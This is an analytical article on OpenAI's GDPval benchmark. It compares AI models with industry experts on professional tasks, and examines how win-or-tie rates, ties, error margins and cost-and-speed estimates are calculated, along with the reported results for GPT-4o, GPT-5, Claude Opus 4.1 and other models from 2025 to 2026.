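# AI models against industry experts on GDPval: win rates, cost and speed, and how they were received, 2025 to 2026

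## What GDPval asks of a model and how a win rate is counted

GDPval tests how well AI models do paid professional work. OpenAI published it on 25 September 2025, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants, film editors and concierges. An experienced professional and a model each complete the same task. Another professional then judges which result is better, without knowing which one came from the model. A model's score is the share of these comparisons that it wins, or more often the share that it wins or ties. The name comes from gross domestic product (GDP), because OpenAI drew the occupations from the industries that contribute most to it.

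OpenAI's announcement *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) cited a GDPval score as evidence that the model, released that December, was the company's first to perform at or above the level of a human expert. Whether such a claim holds depends on what the tasks contain and, to a surprising degree, on how ties are counted.

### Occupations, experts and tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's paper on the test, starts with the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of US GDP and together account for about three quarters of it. From each sector, the researchers chose the five mainly digital occupations that earn the most in total wages. They took each occupation's tasks from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to classify them as manual or knowledge work. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks,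 weighted by importance and frequency, were knowledge work. Retail trade supplied only four occupations, so the total is 44 rather than 45.

This rule is generous enough to include counter and rental clerks, who qualified at 64% in Patwardhan and colleagues' table because answering the telephone and computing charges count as knowledge work. Registered nurses qualified at 81%. In such jobs, GDPval tests the part of the work that ends in a file, such as a nursing care plan.

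The GDPval score counts each occupation equally, regardless of how much its workers earn in total. General and operations managers in the United States together earn about $477 billion a year and concierges about $1.8 billion, but each occupation contributes five tasks to the published results.

The task writers had at least four years of experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. Applicants had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and roughly one in ten got in. The writers' former employers include Goldman Sachs, the BBC and the National Park Service. OpenAI paid them at least $40 an hour, with an occasional bonus for completing more tasks. They adapted the tasks from work in their own careers, and at least three people (five on average) reviewed each task and sent it back for changes.

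OpenAI has published the prompts and reference files for 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five per occupation. All the win rates in the paper come from this "gold subset".

A GDPval task consists of a request and a deliverable, which is the finished product the request calls for. About two thirds of the requests come with at least one reference file. The deliverable may be a spreadsheet, a slide deck, a legal brief, a short video or a design drawing. The average task takes an expert most of a working day.

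Patwardhan and colleagues reproduced one public task in full in their conference presentation of *GDPval*. The model plays a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club offers a secondary membership, the "hale club", that lets new or prospective members stay on the property while they buy or build a house there, and the concierges manage the reservations. The model has to write a standard operating procedure, as a PDF with screenshots, that takes a colleague through a reservation from start to finish. The PDF should look professionally branded and work both on screen and in print. The model is given two Word documents, one with the steps of a reservation and the other with the screenshots.

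Much of the job is already done. Someone at the club has worked out the procedure and written it down, someone has taken the screenshots, and the request specifies the audience, purpose and file format. The model has to turn two rough documents into one good one without dropping a step or misplacing a screenshot. People are paid to do this work, and it is also the part of a concierge's week that best suits a language model.

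Other tasks require more invention. The Decoder's news report on the launch, *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*, describes one in which a mechanical engineer has to design a test bench for a cable-winding system from technical specifications and deliver a 3D model and a presentation.

### One comparison, step by step

The professional who wrote the task also produces a deliverable for it, which serves as the human entry in every later comparison on that task. The model receives the same request and files and has one attempt to produce its own deliverable. It cannot ask the client questions or revise its work after comments, but it can use tools. For the first paper, OpenAI let its own models search the web and run code, and it ran competing models from Anthropic, Google and xAI through their companies' apps, where they handled files better.

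A grader from the same occupation then receives both deliverables, unlabelled. The grader reads the request and the reference files, ranks the two deliverables and writes a justification. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), lists three possible verdicts on the model's work: "better", "as good as" or "worse than" the human's. Each comparison takes over an hour on average, which partly explains why few people outside OpenAI have repeated the exercise with human graders.

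Graders judge each product as a whole, weighing correctness, structure, style, layout and relevance as they see fit. The procedure doesn't specify how to rank a well-formatted spreadsheet with one wrong figure against a poorly formatted one with no wrong figures.

The blinding is also imperfect, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. They removed model names from the file names but did not change the contents. Deliverables from OpenAI's models often contained em dashes, Claude's were often in the first person, and Grok's occasionally contained the word "Grok". A grader who recognised the model might have marked its work down or up, and the published figures don't show which.

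For the first paper, the researchers had each model attempt each of the 220 gold-subset tasks three times, and three different people graded each attempt. That gave nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model.

### Wins, ties and the balanced point

Suppose that a model wins a share *w* of its comparisons, ties a share *t* and loses a share *l*, so that *w* + *t* + *l* = 100%. Two different numbers go by the name of "win rate" in discussions of GDPval:

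- The **clear-win rate** is *w*, the share of comparisons in which the grader preferred the model's deliverable.
- The **win-or-tie rate** is *w* + *t*, the share in which the grader thought the model's deliverable at least as good as the human's. This is OpenAI's usual headline figure.

OpenAI describes a model as reaching parity with human experts when its win-or-tie rate reaches 50%, and the presentation of *GDPval* includes a "50% parity line". That line is too low if there are any ties, because a model that wins as often as it loses would then have a win-or-tie rate above 50%.

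When ties are counted with wins, two equally good workers can both score above 50%. Suppose graders compare the work of two equally good accountants 100 times, with 20 ties and 40 wins for each. Each accountant has won or tied 60 times, so each can truthfully claim to match or beat the other in 60% of cases.

The general rule follows in one step. Between equals, wins and losses are the same, so each is (100% − *t*)/2. Add the ties back and the win-or-tie rate is

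(100% − *t*)/2 + *t* = 50% + *t*/2.

If 20% of comparisons are ties, a model that wins as often as it loses scores 60% on wins plus ties. A model that scores 50% has won only 30% of its comparisons and lost 50%, which is short of parity.

How much this matters depends on how often graders declare a tie, which has varied considerably. The appendix to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 announcement lists both win rates and win-or-tie rates, and the difference between them is the tie share. For GPT-5 the share is 3.3%, which puts the balanced point, where model and expert win equally often, at about 51.7%, so close to 50% that the distinction hardly matters. For the two versions of GPT-5.2 the shares are 14.1% and 21.1%, and the balanced points are about 57% and 60.6%. Closer contests may produce more ties, or the graders may have had different instructions; OpenAI gives no explanation in the announcement. Either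 way, win-or-tie rates from different dates may have different balanced points.

The win-or-tie rate is still a reasonable measure for some purposes. An employer deciding whether to use a model's draft wants to know if it is at least as good as a professional's, and a tie meets that standard as well as a win does. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, likewise credits a tie on a GDPval task with the full dollar value of the work. But the win-or-tie rate doesn't show whether the model is better than the professionals, which requires comparing its wins with its losses.

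The clear-win rate, by contrast, understates performance, since two equals that tie 20% of the time would each score only 40%. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, shows this rate by default on its GDPval page and offers the win-or-tie rate as an option, so the same model can look much weaker there than in an OpenAI announcement. Counting a tie as half a win, *w* + *t*/2, avoids both problems because two equals each score 50% whatever the tie share. The "no ties" row in OpenAI's December appendix comes close to this half-point count for all three models listed.

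### How much of a difference is noise

The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* from *n* independent comparisons is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a rate of 50% across all 1,980 comparisons, the margin is ±2.2 percentage points.

The nine comparisons on one task are not fully independent, because they share a request, a set of reference files and a single human deliverable. If the human expert did a poor job on that task, the model benefits in all nine. The nine verdicts also cover only three model attempts, each judged three times.

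Statisticians have a standard correction for this. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing language models for cultural values, gives Kish's version, in which the variance grows by a factor of 1 + ρ(*n̄* − 1), where *n̄* is the number of measurements per item and ρ is the correlation between them. It also quotes the warning in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that several answers to one question are not independent draws. With nine comparisons per task the factor is 1 + 8ρ, so nothing changes if ρ is zero. If ρ is 1, meaning all nine comparisons on a task always come out alike, the variance is nine times as large and the margin triples to ±6.6 points, the same as if there had been only 220 comparisons. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, cites Miller for cases in language model evaluation where the properly calculated error was more than three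 times the one usually reported.

The margins get much worse when one looks at a part of the results. Patwardhan and colleagues also published win rates by sector and by occupation, and these rest on very few tasks:

| Result | Tasks | Comparisons per model | Margin if all comparisons are independent | Margin if the task is the real unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole gold subset | 220 | 1,980 | ±2 points | ±7 points |
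| One sector (five occupations) | 25 | 225 | ±7 points | ±20 points |
| One occupation | 5 | 45 | ±15 points | ±44 points |

The formula is crude for five tasks, but the conclusion still holds. A chart that shows a model beating pharmacists and losing to editors provides almost no information about either occupation.

The margin of error for the overall score lies between ±2 and ±7 points, and the rate at which graders agree helps narrow that range. Patwardhan and colleagues found that two professionals who judged the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win or a loss as half an agreement. A gap of two or three points between models may therefore reflect who did the grading as much as the quality of the work. Graders who chose at random would agree about half the time, so 71% agreement is equivalent to a correlation of very roughly 0.4. With that correlation,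 Kish's formula gives a margin of about ±4.5 points for all nine comparisons. The true margin is probably a bit smaller, because two separate attempts by a model should differ more than two readings of the same attempt.

The larger margins apply to claims about professional work in general, from which the 220 tasks are a sample. For claims about only these 220 tasks, the margin is closer to the smaller figure. Because every model is given the same tasks and judged against the same human deliverables, some of the luck cancels when two models are compared with each other. A three-point lead of one model over another is therefore somewhat better evidence than a three-point lead of a model over the humans, though still weak.

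Agreement of 71% may seem low for experienced professionals. In one check, researchers showed fresh graders GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human's, and 23% of the new ratings put the model ahead. Much of the disagreement comes from asking graders which deliverable they prefer. *MKA* (2026), a more recent evaluation of AI agents on professional tasks, applied the same agreement measure to people who marked fixed criteria as pass or fail, and they agreed 99.8% of the time. Fixed criteria produce more consistent grades, but they can't be used to record that one memo is better overall than another. OpenAI chose to measure that preference and accepted less consistent grades.

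OpenAI also built an automated grader, a model that predicts which deliverable a human expert would prefer. The grader agrees with human graders 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which human graders agree with each other, but it agrees with them less often on work by capable OpenAI models. OpenAI offers the grader as an experimental service and does not treat it as a replacement for the experts.

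### What the comparison leaves out

All the tasks happen on a computer. GDPval excludes physical work by design, along with tasks that depend on a lot of unwritten knowledge, personal data, a company's own software or talking to other people. The excluded work is a large part of the job in many of the 44 occupations, including real estate, where an agent's value seldom comes from preparing brochures.

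Graders also rated 89% of the gold-subset requests as well specified, meaning that the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work. But someone has to work out those details first. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who must talk to a client before knowing whether a legal brief is the right thing to write. To test how much the detail helps, OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out information such as where in the files to find a given number, and had experts grade GPT-5's results. The model did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A human with the shorter request might also have done worse, but a human at work can usually ask for the missing information.

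GDPval gives a model a single attempt at each task, so it does not test whether the model can improve a draft after criticism. Much professional work consists of such revision, once a client or a manager has seen the first version. Leaving it out can help or hurt a model's results. A model that loses on a formatting error, for example, might well fix it when told.

The human side of each comparison is one deliverable by one expert. That expert also wrote the task, often from a job they had done, and so knew the background better than any outsider could. But they were doing contract work for a data set, with no client waiting and no reputation at stake. No second professional does the same task for the same graders, so nobody knows how often one expert's work would beat or tie another's on these 220 tasks.

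## September 2025: the first results, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.1

Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had the best score in the first round of results. Graders rated its work at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5, released the month before, came second with 38.8%. GPT-4o, the company's main model in spring 2024, came last with 12.4%.

OpenAI tested seven models in all. Its o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as GPT-5 also can. It also tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.

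The first column of figures below comes from OpenAI's chart, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* and TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. The second contains the "win rates" that Patwardhan and colleagues used to estimate cost savings in the GDPval paper. The third comes from TechCrunch's launch report, which BusinessGhana reposted.

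| Model | Developer | Wins or ties, OpenAI's chart | "Win rate" in the paper's cost estimates | Wins or ties, TechCrunch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 47.6% | – | 49% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 38.8% | 39.0% | 40.6% |
| o3 | OpenAI | 34.1% | 35.2% | – |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | – | 29.1% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | between GPT-4o and GPT-5 | – | – |
| Grok 4 | xAI | between GPT-4o and GPT-5 | – | – |
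| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 12.4% | 12.5% | 13.7% |

OpenAI said in December that GPT-5 tied with the expert 3.3% of the time. If that share also holds for the September results, GPT-5 beat the expert outright about 35.5% of the time and lost about 61%.

Claude's 47.6% is slightly below the 50% that OpenAI calls parity. If Claude tied as rarely as GPT-5 did, it needed just under 52% to win as often as it lost. That is about four points above its score, and the margin of error on a score like this is about 4.5 points, so Claude may already have been as good as the experts at these kinds of task, or it may have been several points worse. Its 8.8-point lead over GPT-5 is harder to explain by chance, while GPT-5's 4.7-point lead over o3 is much less certain.

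Results varied widely by type of work. Claude came first in eight of the nine sectors, according to TechRadar. The strongest models nearly matched the experts in government, retail and wholesale trade, while every model did badly in some other sectors. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that graders usually preferred both Claude and GPT-5 to the human at software development. Gizmodo lists Claude's best and worst occupations, from counter and rental clerks at 81% down to industrial engineers and film and video editors at 17% and audio and video technicians at 2%. With only five tasks per occupation, most of these differences mean little. The 2% is an exception, because it amounts to about one success in 45 comparisons and has a likely technical cause.

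Patwardhan and colleagues also found that the models' win rates were highest on tasks that take an expert under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

### Conflicting figures

OpenAI was inconsistent in describing how well the models did. In the first version of the paper, right after giving Claude's 47.6%, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that model deliverables matched or beat the experts' in "just over half the tasks". They kept the phrase in October and changed it to "just under half" in the version for the 2026 ICLR conference. OpenAI had used "just under half" in its announcement from the start.

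"Just under half" is accurate for Claude Opus 4.1, but the paper's sentence, even after the correction, reads as if it applied to models in general. GPT-5 scored only 39%, and the other five models scored lower.

The announcement's main text says OpenAI's performance "more than doubled" from GPT-4o to GPT-5, while a chart caption says it "more than tripled in a year". It rose from 12.4% to 38.8%, a factor of 3.1, so both multiples are correct and the caption's is closer, though the period was nearer to 15 months than a year.

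TechCrunch's figures are harder to explain. They are higher than the chart's by 1.3 points for GPT-4o, 1.8 for GPT-5 and 1.4 for Claude. A different way of counting ties can't be the reason, since the chart already counts every tie in the model's favour. Reporters may have received numbers from an earlier draft. Patwardhan and colleagues mention an earlier version of the gold subset, on which win rates don't match those in the main results. The differences are well inside the margin of error, but comparing the 40.6% reported for GPT-5 with a later model's score could mislead if the two figures come from different series.

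The cost estimates contain a last inconsistency. Patwardhan and colleagues define the win rate there as the share of comparisons in which the grader rated the model's work better than the human's, which would exclude ties. But they use 39.0% for GPT-5, which is almost exactly its win-or-tie rate and 3.5 points above the clear-win rate implied by the December announcement. Either the definition is wrong or the figures come from a different set of gradings.

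### Apps for some models, an API for others

OpenAI gave its own models web search and code tools and ran them through its API, the interface that lets other programs call a model. It ran competitors' models in those companies' apps. Anthropic had recently added a feature for creating and editing files to the Claude app, and Patwardhan and colleagues wanted to include it.

This was a fair-minded choice, since it aimed to get the best performance out of each competitor, but it makes the ranking a comparison of products as well as models. An app adds instructions and tools that the user doesn't see. Anthropic had designed Claude's new tools for producing office documents, while GPT-5 had to build its slides and spreadsheets with general-purpose code. Some of Claude's 8.8-point lead may therefore come from the software around the model. OpenAI could only have found out by running both models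 with the same tools, which it didn't do for the paper.

The apps also limited what the models could do. Patwardhan and colleagues list the file types that each app accepted. Claude could not take audio or video files directly, which probably explains much of its 2% for audio and video technicians, who work largely with such files. It also read PDFs of more than 100 pages as text only. Gemini accepted both audio and video. Grok rejected MP3 audio and was unreliable with ZIP archives.

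Gemini and Grok often wrote that they would provide a file and then didn't. An employer who asked for a spreadsheet would rightly count that as a failure, but the cause may have been the app rather than the model, and a small software update could have fixed it.

Comparisons among OpenAI's own models don't have this problem, because those models had similar tools. The apps also gave no data on running time or number of tokens (the units of text in which companies measure use), so OpenAI's estimates of speed and cost cover only its own models.

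### Why graders preferred Claude or GPT-5

Patwardhan and colleagues credit Claude with better-looking work, particularly in document formatting and slide layout. Their account of GPT-5's strength has changed. In the first version of their paper they named accuracy, by which they meant following instructions carefully and calculating correctly. The announcement, published the same day, also named accuracy, but its example was "finding domain-specific knowledge". In the conference version they named instruction following, such as delivering the right file format and including every section.

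The Decoder reported win rates by file type, taken from a chart in the paper. On plain text, GPT-5 had a win rate of 22% and Claude 14%. Claude's rate was far higher on PDFs (46%), Excel files (45%), PowerPoint slides (48%) and a mixed group of other formats (50%). GPT-5 had 36% on Excel files and 49% on the mixed group.

GPT-5's advantage was in plain text, the format where both models did worst. Plain text made up less than a fifth of the deliverables, at most 43 tasks, so a difference of eight points could easily be chance. The first version of the paper described text as "more of a measure of pure textual intelligence", which made GPT-5's lead there sound more important than Claude's overall lead, but the phrase no longer appeared in the paper by October.

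The drop from about 46% to 14% for Claude is too large to be chance. The Decoder suggests that graders reward neat layout and good visuals, which can't earn a model points in plain text. The difference may instead come from the tasks, since Patwardhan and colleagues caution that text deliverables tend to come from different occupations and types of task than the others do. Experts in occupations that deliver plain text may write better.

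The other evidence is the graders' written justifications. Patwardhan and colleagues read them, identified three broad kinds of failure, and had a model sort the justifications into these and into narrower types. The table below adds up the narrower types from the conference version of their paper. Each figure is a percentage of all the evaluated model's comparisons, including those it won.

| Failure named by the grader | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
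|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Missing files, content or visuals, or wrong format | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |

These figures support the paper's claim about Claude's formatting, but not its claims about GPT-5. Claude had slightly fewer failures to follow instructions than GPT-5. GPT-5 made fewer factual errors, but the difference, about 44 against 53 out of 1,980 comparisons, is no more than chance would produce. The first version of the paper also attributed GPT-5's losses mainly to formatting, while in these figures it lost more often because something was missing. The middle row shows the main reason Gemini and Grok did worse than the two leaders.

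TechCrunch reported that OpenAI attributed Claude's high score to pleasing graphics rather than better performance. In the table, formatting accounts for only 2.3 points of the 8.8-point gap, and Claude also left out less of the required content. But the table covers fewer than a third of either leader's losses. Graders often gave no clear reason, or one that fits none of the categories, and a general preference for Claude's style might not appear in the table.

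Work that lost a comparison was usually still usable. Other experts rated GPT-5's losing deliverables, most often as "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that covered deliverables that would insult a customer or give a wrong diagnosis. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, roughly 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use, and nearly 2% were dangerous or harmful. The experts didn't rate the human deliverables this way, so these rates can't be compared with a human one.

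### A straight line through four models

Patwardhan and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's models were improving "roughly linearly" on GDPval, and the announcement described "a clear linear trend". The paper covers four OpenAI models, but o3 and o4-mini came out on the same day, so the trend is based on only three release dates, in May 2024, April 2025 and August 2025.

From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the win-or-tie rate rose by 26.4 points in just under 15 months, or about 1.8 points a month. A straight line between the two puts o3 at about 32%, close to its actual score of 34.1%, but with so few dates many curves would fit about as well. If anything, the gains slowed, from about 2 points a month before o3 to 1.3 after it, though the margins of error are too wide to be sure. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) described the gains as accelerating, which these figures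 don't support.

About 22 of the 26 points of the rise came between GPT-4o and o3. GPT-4o answers more or less straight away and o3 is a reasoning model, so the trend could be one large jump from a new method followed by a small improvement. The small improvement also depends on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. OpenAI lets users choose low, medium or high, and the chart shows o3 and GPT-5 at high. The setting changed GPT-5's score by up to 6.1 points, so at its weakest setting GPT-5 might have scored about 33%, slightly below o3 at high effort.

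Even a perfect straight line could not continue for long, because a percentage has to stay between 0 and 100. This line puts the win-or-tie rate at about −13% in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, at zero in October 2023, and above 100% after mid-2028. The practical ceiling is below 100%, because graders disagree so often that even a much better model would lose some comparisons.

A more plausible shape is an S-curve. Suppose that *d* is the model's advantage in quality over the expert, negative if the model is worse, and that the chance of the model winning is

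*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)).

When *d* is 0, the model wins half the time. Raising *d* from 0 to 1 takes the win rate from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 3 to 4 takes it only from 95% to 98%. If a model improves at a steady pace, its win rate therefore rises slowly at first, quickly around 50%, and slowly again near 100%.

An S-curve is nearly straight between 12% and 39%. One drawn through GPT-4o and GPT-5 puts o3 at about 30%, compared with 32% for the straight line, and o3's actual 34.1% is within the margin of error of both. Their forecasts differ more, with the S-curve reaching 50% around the end of 2025 and the straight line in February 2026.

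Tejal Patwardhan, who led the work, told TechCrunch that she expected the trend to continue. Scores rose faster than either curve predicted. In their 2026 conference presentation, Patwardhan and colleagues reported roughly 74% wins or ties for the top model. By that spring, the straight line would have reached only about 54% and the S-curve about 60%. Some of the difference may come from ties, which had become much more common by December 2025.

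### Attempts to raise the score

OpenAI also tested how much GPT-5 and o3 could improve without a new model. The simplest method, raising the reasoning effort, added up to 4.3 points for o3 and 6.1 for GPT-5. Either gain alone could be partly luck, but a real effect is more likely because both models improved.

In a second experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote better instructions to fix GPT-5's formatting mistakes. More than half of its PDFs had contained stray black squares where a character failed to display, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had what they called "egregious" formatting errors. The new prompt, which is long and general-purpose, bans emojis and a special kind of hyphen that many computers don't display properly. It then has the model convert every page or slide to an image, check each image for cut-off or overlapping text, compare the result with the original request,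 and start the checks again if anything is wrong.

GPT-5 visually inspected its own work in 97% of cases, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, but 64% of the PowerPoint files still had egregious errors, so GPT-5 must often have missed the errors or been unable to fix them.

GPT-5's win rate against the experts rose by 5 points. It isn't clear how much of this came from the prompt, because the researchers also changed the software around the model. They let GPT-5 download material from the internet and had it produce four versions of each deliverable, from which another copy of GPT-5 picked the best. The paper's text attributes the gain to the prompt, while the chart's caption attributes it to both the prompt and the software.

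Five points is more than half of Claude's lead over GPT-5. If a little work on a prompt and some extra computing can gain that much, the ranking of models in September 2025 depended a good deal on how much effort went into each set-up. Claude might also have improved with a prompt like this, but OpenAI didn't try it. Graders' preference for good layout is unlikely to explain, on its own, the gap of more than 30 points between Claude's PDFs and its plain text, because removing the black squares and a quarter of the badly formatted slide files gained GPT-5 at most 5 points.

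OpenAI reported in the announcement that it had also given an internal, experimental version of GPT-5 further training to see if this would improve its performance on GDPval. Performance improved, but OpenAI gave no figure and did not describe the training material, which matters for interpreting later scores. Training on a wide range of professional work would probably make a model more useful in general, but training on tasks written by the same experts in the same format, such as the 1,100 GDPval tasks that OpenAI has not published, could raise its score more than its usefulness. OpenAI also mentioned gains from larger models, again without numbers.

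In the remaining experiment, OpenAI made the task harder by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length, and GPT-5's win rate fell. This experiment used the earlier version of the gold subset, so its win rates are not comparable with the 38.8% in the main results.

The paper's abstract presents this experiment as evidence that "increased task context" improves performance, which goes a little further than the test does. GPT-5 did worse when information was removed from a complete request, but nobody tested whether it did better when information was added to one. The comparison may also have been uneven, because the paper mentions new deliverables only from GPT-5. The human entries were presumably still the ones that experts had made from the full requests, or from their own knowledge of the job.

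## How much faster and cheaper: from "100x" to 1.4 times

When OpenAI launched GDPval, it announced that leading models can complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than industry experts. It immediately added that these figures cover only the model's running time and API charges, and leave out the human oversight, repeated attempts and integration that a real workplace needs. Axios included this caveat in its report.

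The GDPval paper estimates how much time and money a model saves when an expert checks its work and redoes whatever isn't good enough. For GPT-5, the factor of 100 falls to between 1.12 and 1.39 for time and between 1.18 and 1.63 for cost. The paper calculates these figures from averages and did not time anyone working this way.

### Where the inputs come from

The calculation uses three quantities, each with a version in minutes and a version in dollars.

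*H* is the time a human expert needs to complete a task without AI, 404 minutes on average. The experts who wrote the tasks reported these times, and several reviewers from the same occupation checked them and corrected errors. The researchers calculated the cost by multiplying the hours by the occupation's median US hourly wage, which gives an average of $361 per task. They note that people as experienced as their experts would probably charge more.

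*R* is the time or cost of reviewing a model's deliverable, 109 minutes or $86. OpenAI's software recorded how long graders spent on their comparisons, and the researchers averaged the times for each grader's first look at a task.

*M* is the model's time or cost per task. The researchers ran each model three times on each task and averaged the response times and charges. For GPT-5, the published ratios imply averages of about 4.5 minutes and 76 cents per task.

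The human times are the least reliable of these inputs. The same paper's summary of the 220 tasks gives averages of 9.49 hours and $398, rather than the 6.7 hours and $361 used here, and Patwardhan and colleagues don't explain the difference. A few very long tasks, including one of 100 hours, pull the average time in that summary above the median of 5 hours.

### Three ways to use a model

The **naive ratio** is the human's time or cost divided by the model's (*H*/*M*). For GPT-5, it is about 90 for time (404/4.5) and 474 for cost. So "100x faster" rounds its speed advantage up slightly, while "100x cheaper" understates its cost advantage nearly fivefold.

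The naive ratio ignores quality, so a model that returned a blank page would score higher than any of the four OpenAI models. GPT-4o has the best ratios of the four, 327 for time and 5,172 for cost, but by far the worst win rate.

In the next scenario the expert **tries once**. The model produces a draft, the expert reviews it, and if it isn't good enough the expert does the whole task from scratch. If *w* is the chance that the draft is good enough, the expected time is

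*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*.

For GPT-5, Patwardhan and colleagues set *w* at 39.0%. Running the model takes 4.5 minutes and reviewing the draft takes 109. In the other 61% of cases, the expert then spends another 404 minutes doing the task, which adds 246 minutes on average. The total is 360 minutes, compared with 404 for the expert alone, so using the model is 1.12 times faster. The same calculation for cost gives $0.76 + $86 + $220, or about $307, compared with $361 for the expert alone, which makes it 1.18 times cheaper.

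An expert can also **keep trying**, asking for new drafts until one is good enough. With a 39% chance each time, this takes 1/0.39 or about 2.6 drafts on average, and each costs *M* + *R*. The expected time is

(*M* + *R*)/*w* = 113.5/0.39 = 291 minutes,

which makes the expert 1.39 times as fast. The cost is about $222, for a ratio of 1.63 in the paper (the rounded inputs give 1.62). This is the limit for someone who never gives up, so the expert in this scenario never does the task personally and only reads drafts. With a limit of three drafts before doing the work alone, the ratio would be about 1.28.

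| Model | *w* | Time: naive | Time: try once | Time: keep trying | Cost: naive | Cost: try once | Cost: keep trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

A ratio below 1 means the expert would have been better off without the model. With GPT-4o, trying once takes 1.2 + 109 + 0.875 × 404, or about 464 minutes, an hour more than doing the task alone. An expert who keeps trying until a draft is good enough needs eight drafts on average and spends nearly 15 hours, almost all of it reviewing bad work.

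A speed ratio of 1.39 means taking 28% less time, and a cost ratio of 1.63 means spending 39% less money. *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, from business professor Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, describes the same results as "forty percent faster and sixty percent cheaper". "Forty percent faster" is a fair description of the speed, but a 60% saving would need a cost ratio of 2.5.

### The break-even win rate

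Asking for a draft costs *M* + *R* and saves *H* with probability *w*. It is worth doing if *wH* is larger than *M* + *R*, so the break-even win rate is

(*M* + *R*)/*H*.

The threshold is 28% for time (113.5/404, using GPT-5's running time) and 24% for cost (86.76/361). The same threshold applies before each further draft, so all the models above it do better when the expert keeps trying, while GPT-4o does worse. At 29.1%, o4-mini is just above the threshold for time.

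The model's own speed hardly affects the result. If GPT-5 were instantaneous, the break-even rate would fall only to 27%, because nearly all the time spent trying the model is the expert's reading time. Review also limits how much time even a perfect model could save. With *w* at 100%, each task would still take 113.5 minutes, so the time ratio can't exceed 404/113.5, or 3.56. Lijo (2026) derives this ceiling in *Counting the Bandages* and treats any ratio from 1.12 to 3.56 as possible for GPT-5, depending on how much work it takes to repair a failed draft. An instantaneous model would raise the ceiling only to 3.7.

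The break-even rate is much more sensitive to *H*. With the 9.49-hour average from the paper's other table, the rate drops to 20%, and GPT-5's time ratios rise to 1.24 and 1.96. If the tasks took only half of the 404 minutes, the rate would be 56%, and an expert trying GPT-5 once would lose time, with a ratio of 0.85.

The lower figure is worth taking seriously. *Joules-to-GDP*, the study of economic value and energy, includes new expert times for the same 220 tasks, with a median of 2.34 hours, less than half the 5 hours in OpenAI's table. Shorter tasks should also be quicker to review, which would reduce the effect of the lower median, but neither paper measures by how much.

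### Assumptions that favour the human

The formula assumes that a draft that loses to the expert's work is worthless and that the expert starts again. But only about 29% of the ratings for GPT-5's losing drafts were "bad" or "catastrophic", so most had some value. If the expert redid only that share and used the rest unchanged, the extra work would take 0.61 × 0.29 × 404, or about 71 minutes per task, and the ratio for a single try would rise from 1.12 to about 2.2. An employer who wants the best available work wouldn't accept all the remaining drafts, but many could be fixed in much less than 404 minutes. Even when the expert starts again, the review has some value because the expert has already read the request and the files.

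The formula also includes a review of the model's work but not of the human's, although Patwardhan and colleagues point out that professionals often check their own work or have a supervisor check it. If every human deliverable also needed a 109-minute review, the task would take 513 minutes without AI, and GPT-5's ratios would be about 1.20 for one try and 1.76 for repeated tries. These ratios also don't account for the possibility that the human's work is unsatisfactory.

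### Assumptions that favour the model

The figure of 1.39 depends on every new draft having the same 39% chance of success, however many drafts have already failed. But some tasks are too hard for a model no matter how often it retries. In the extreme case, GPT-5 would always succeed on 39% of the tasks and never on the others. Retrying would then be useless, and the best available ratio would be 1.12.

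*Joules-to-GDP* has data on this from GLM 5.2, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai. The researchers ran it four times on each task and credited it with the task's full dollar value if any attempt won or tied. The model earned an average of $74.19 per task with one attempt, $85.75 with two and $93.42 with four. It won or tied on about 58% of tasks, by the paper's weighting, so if attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, a second attempt would have added about 42% as much value as the first. It added 16%, because the model mostly failed again on the tasks it had failed the first time.

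These retries reused the same request. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that their formula therefore underestimates the savings from using the model, since a real expert would improve the request after each failure and review the next draft faster. Both effects are plausible, but the paper includes no measurement of either.

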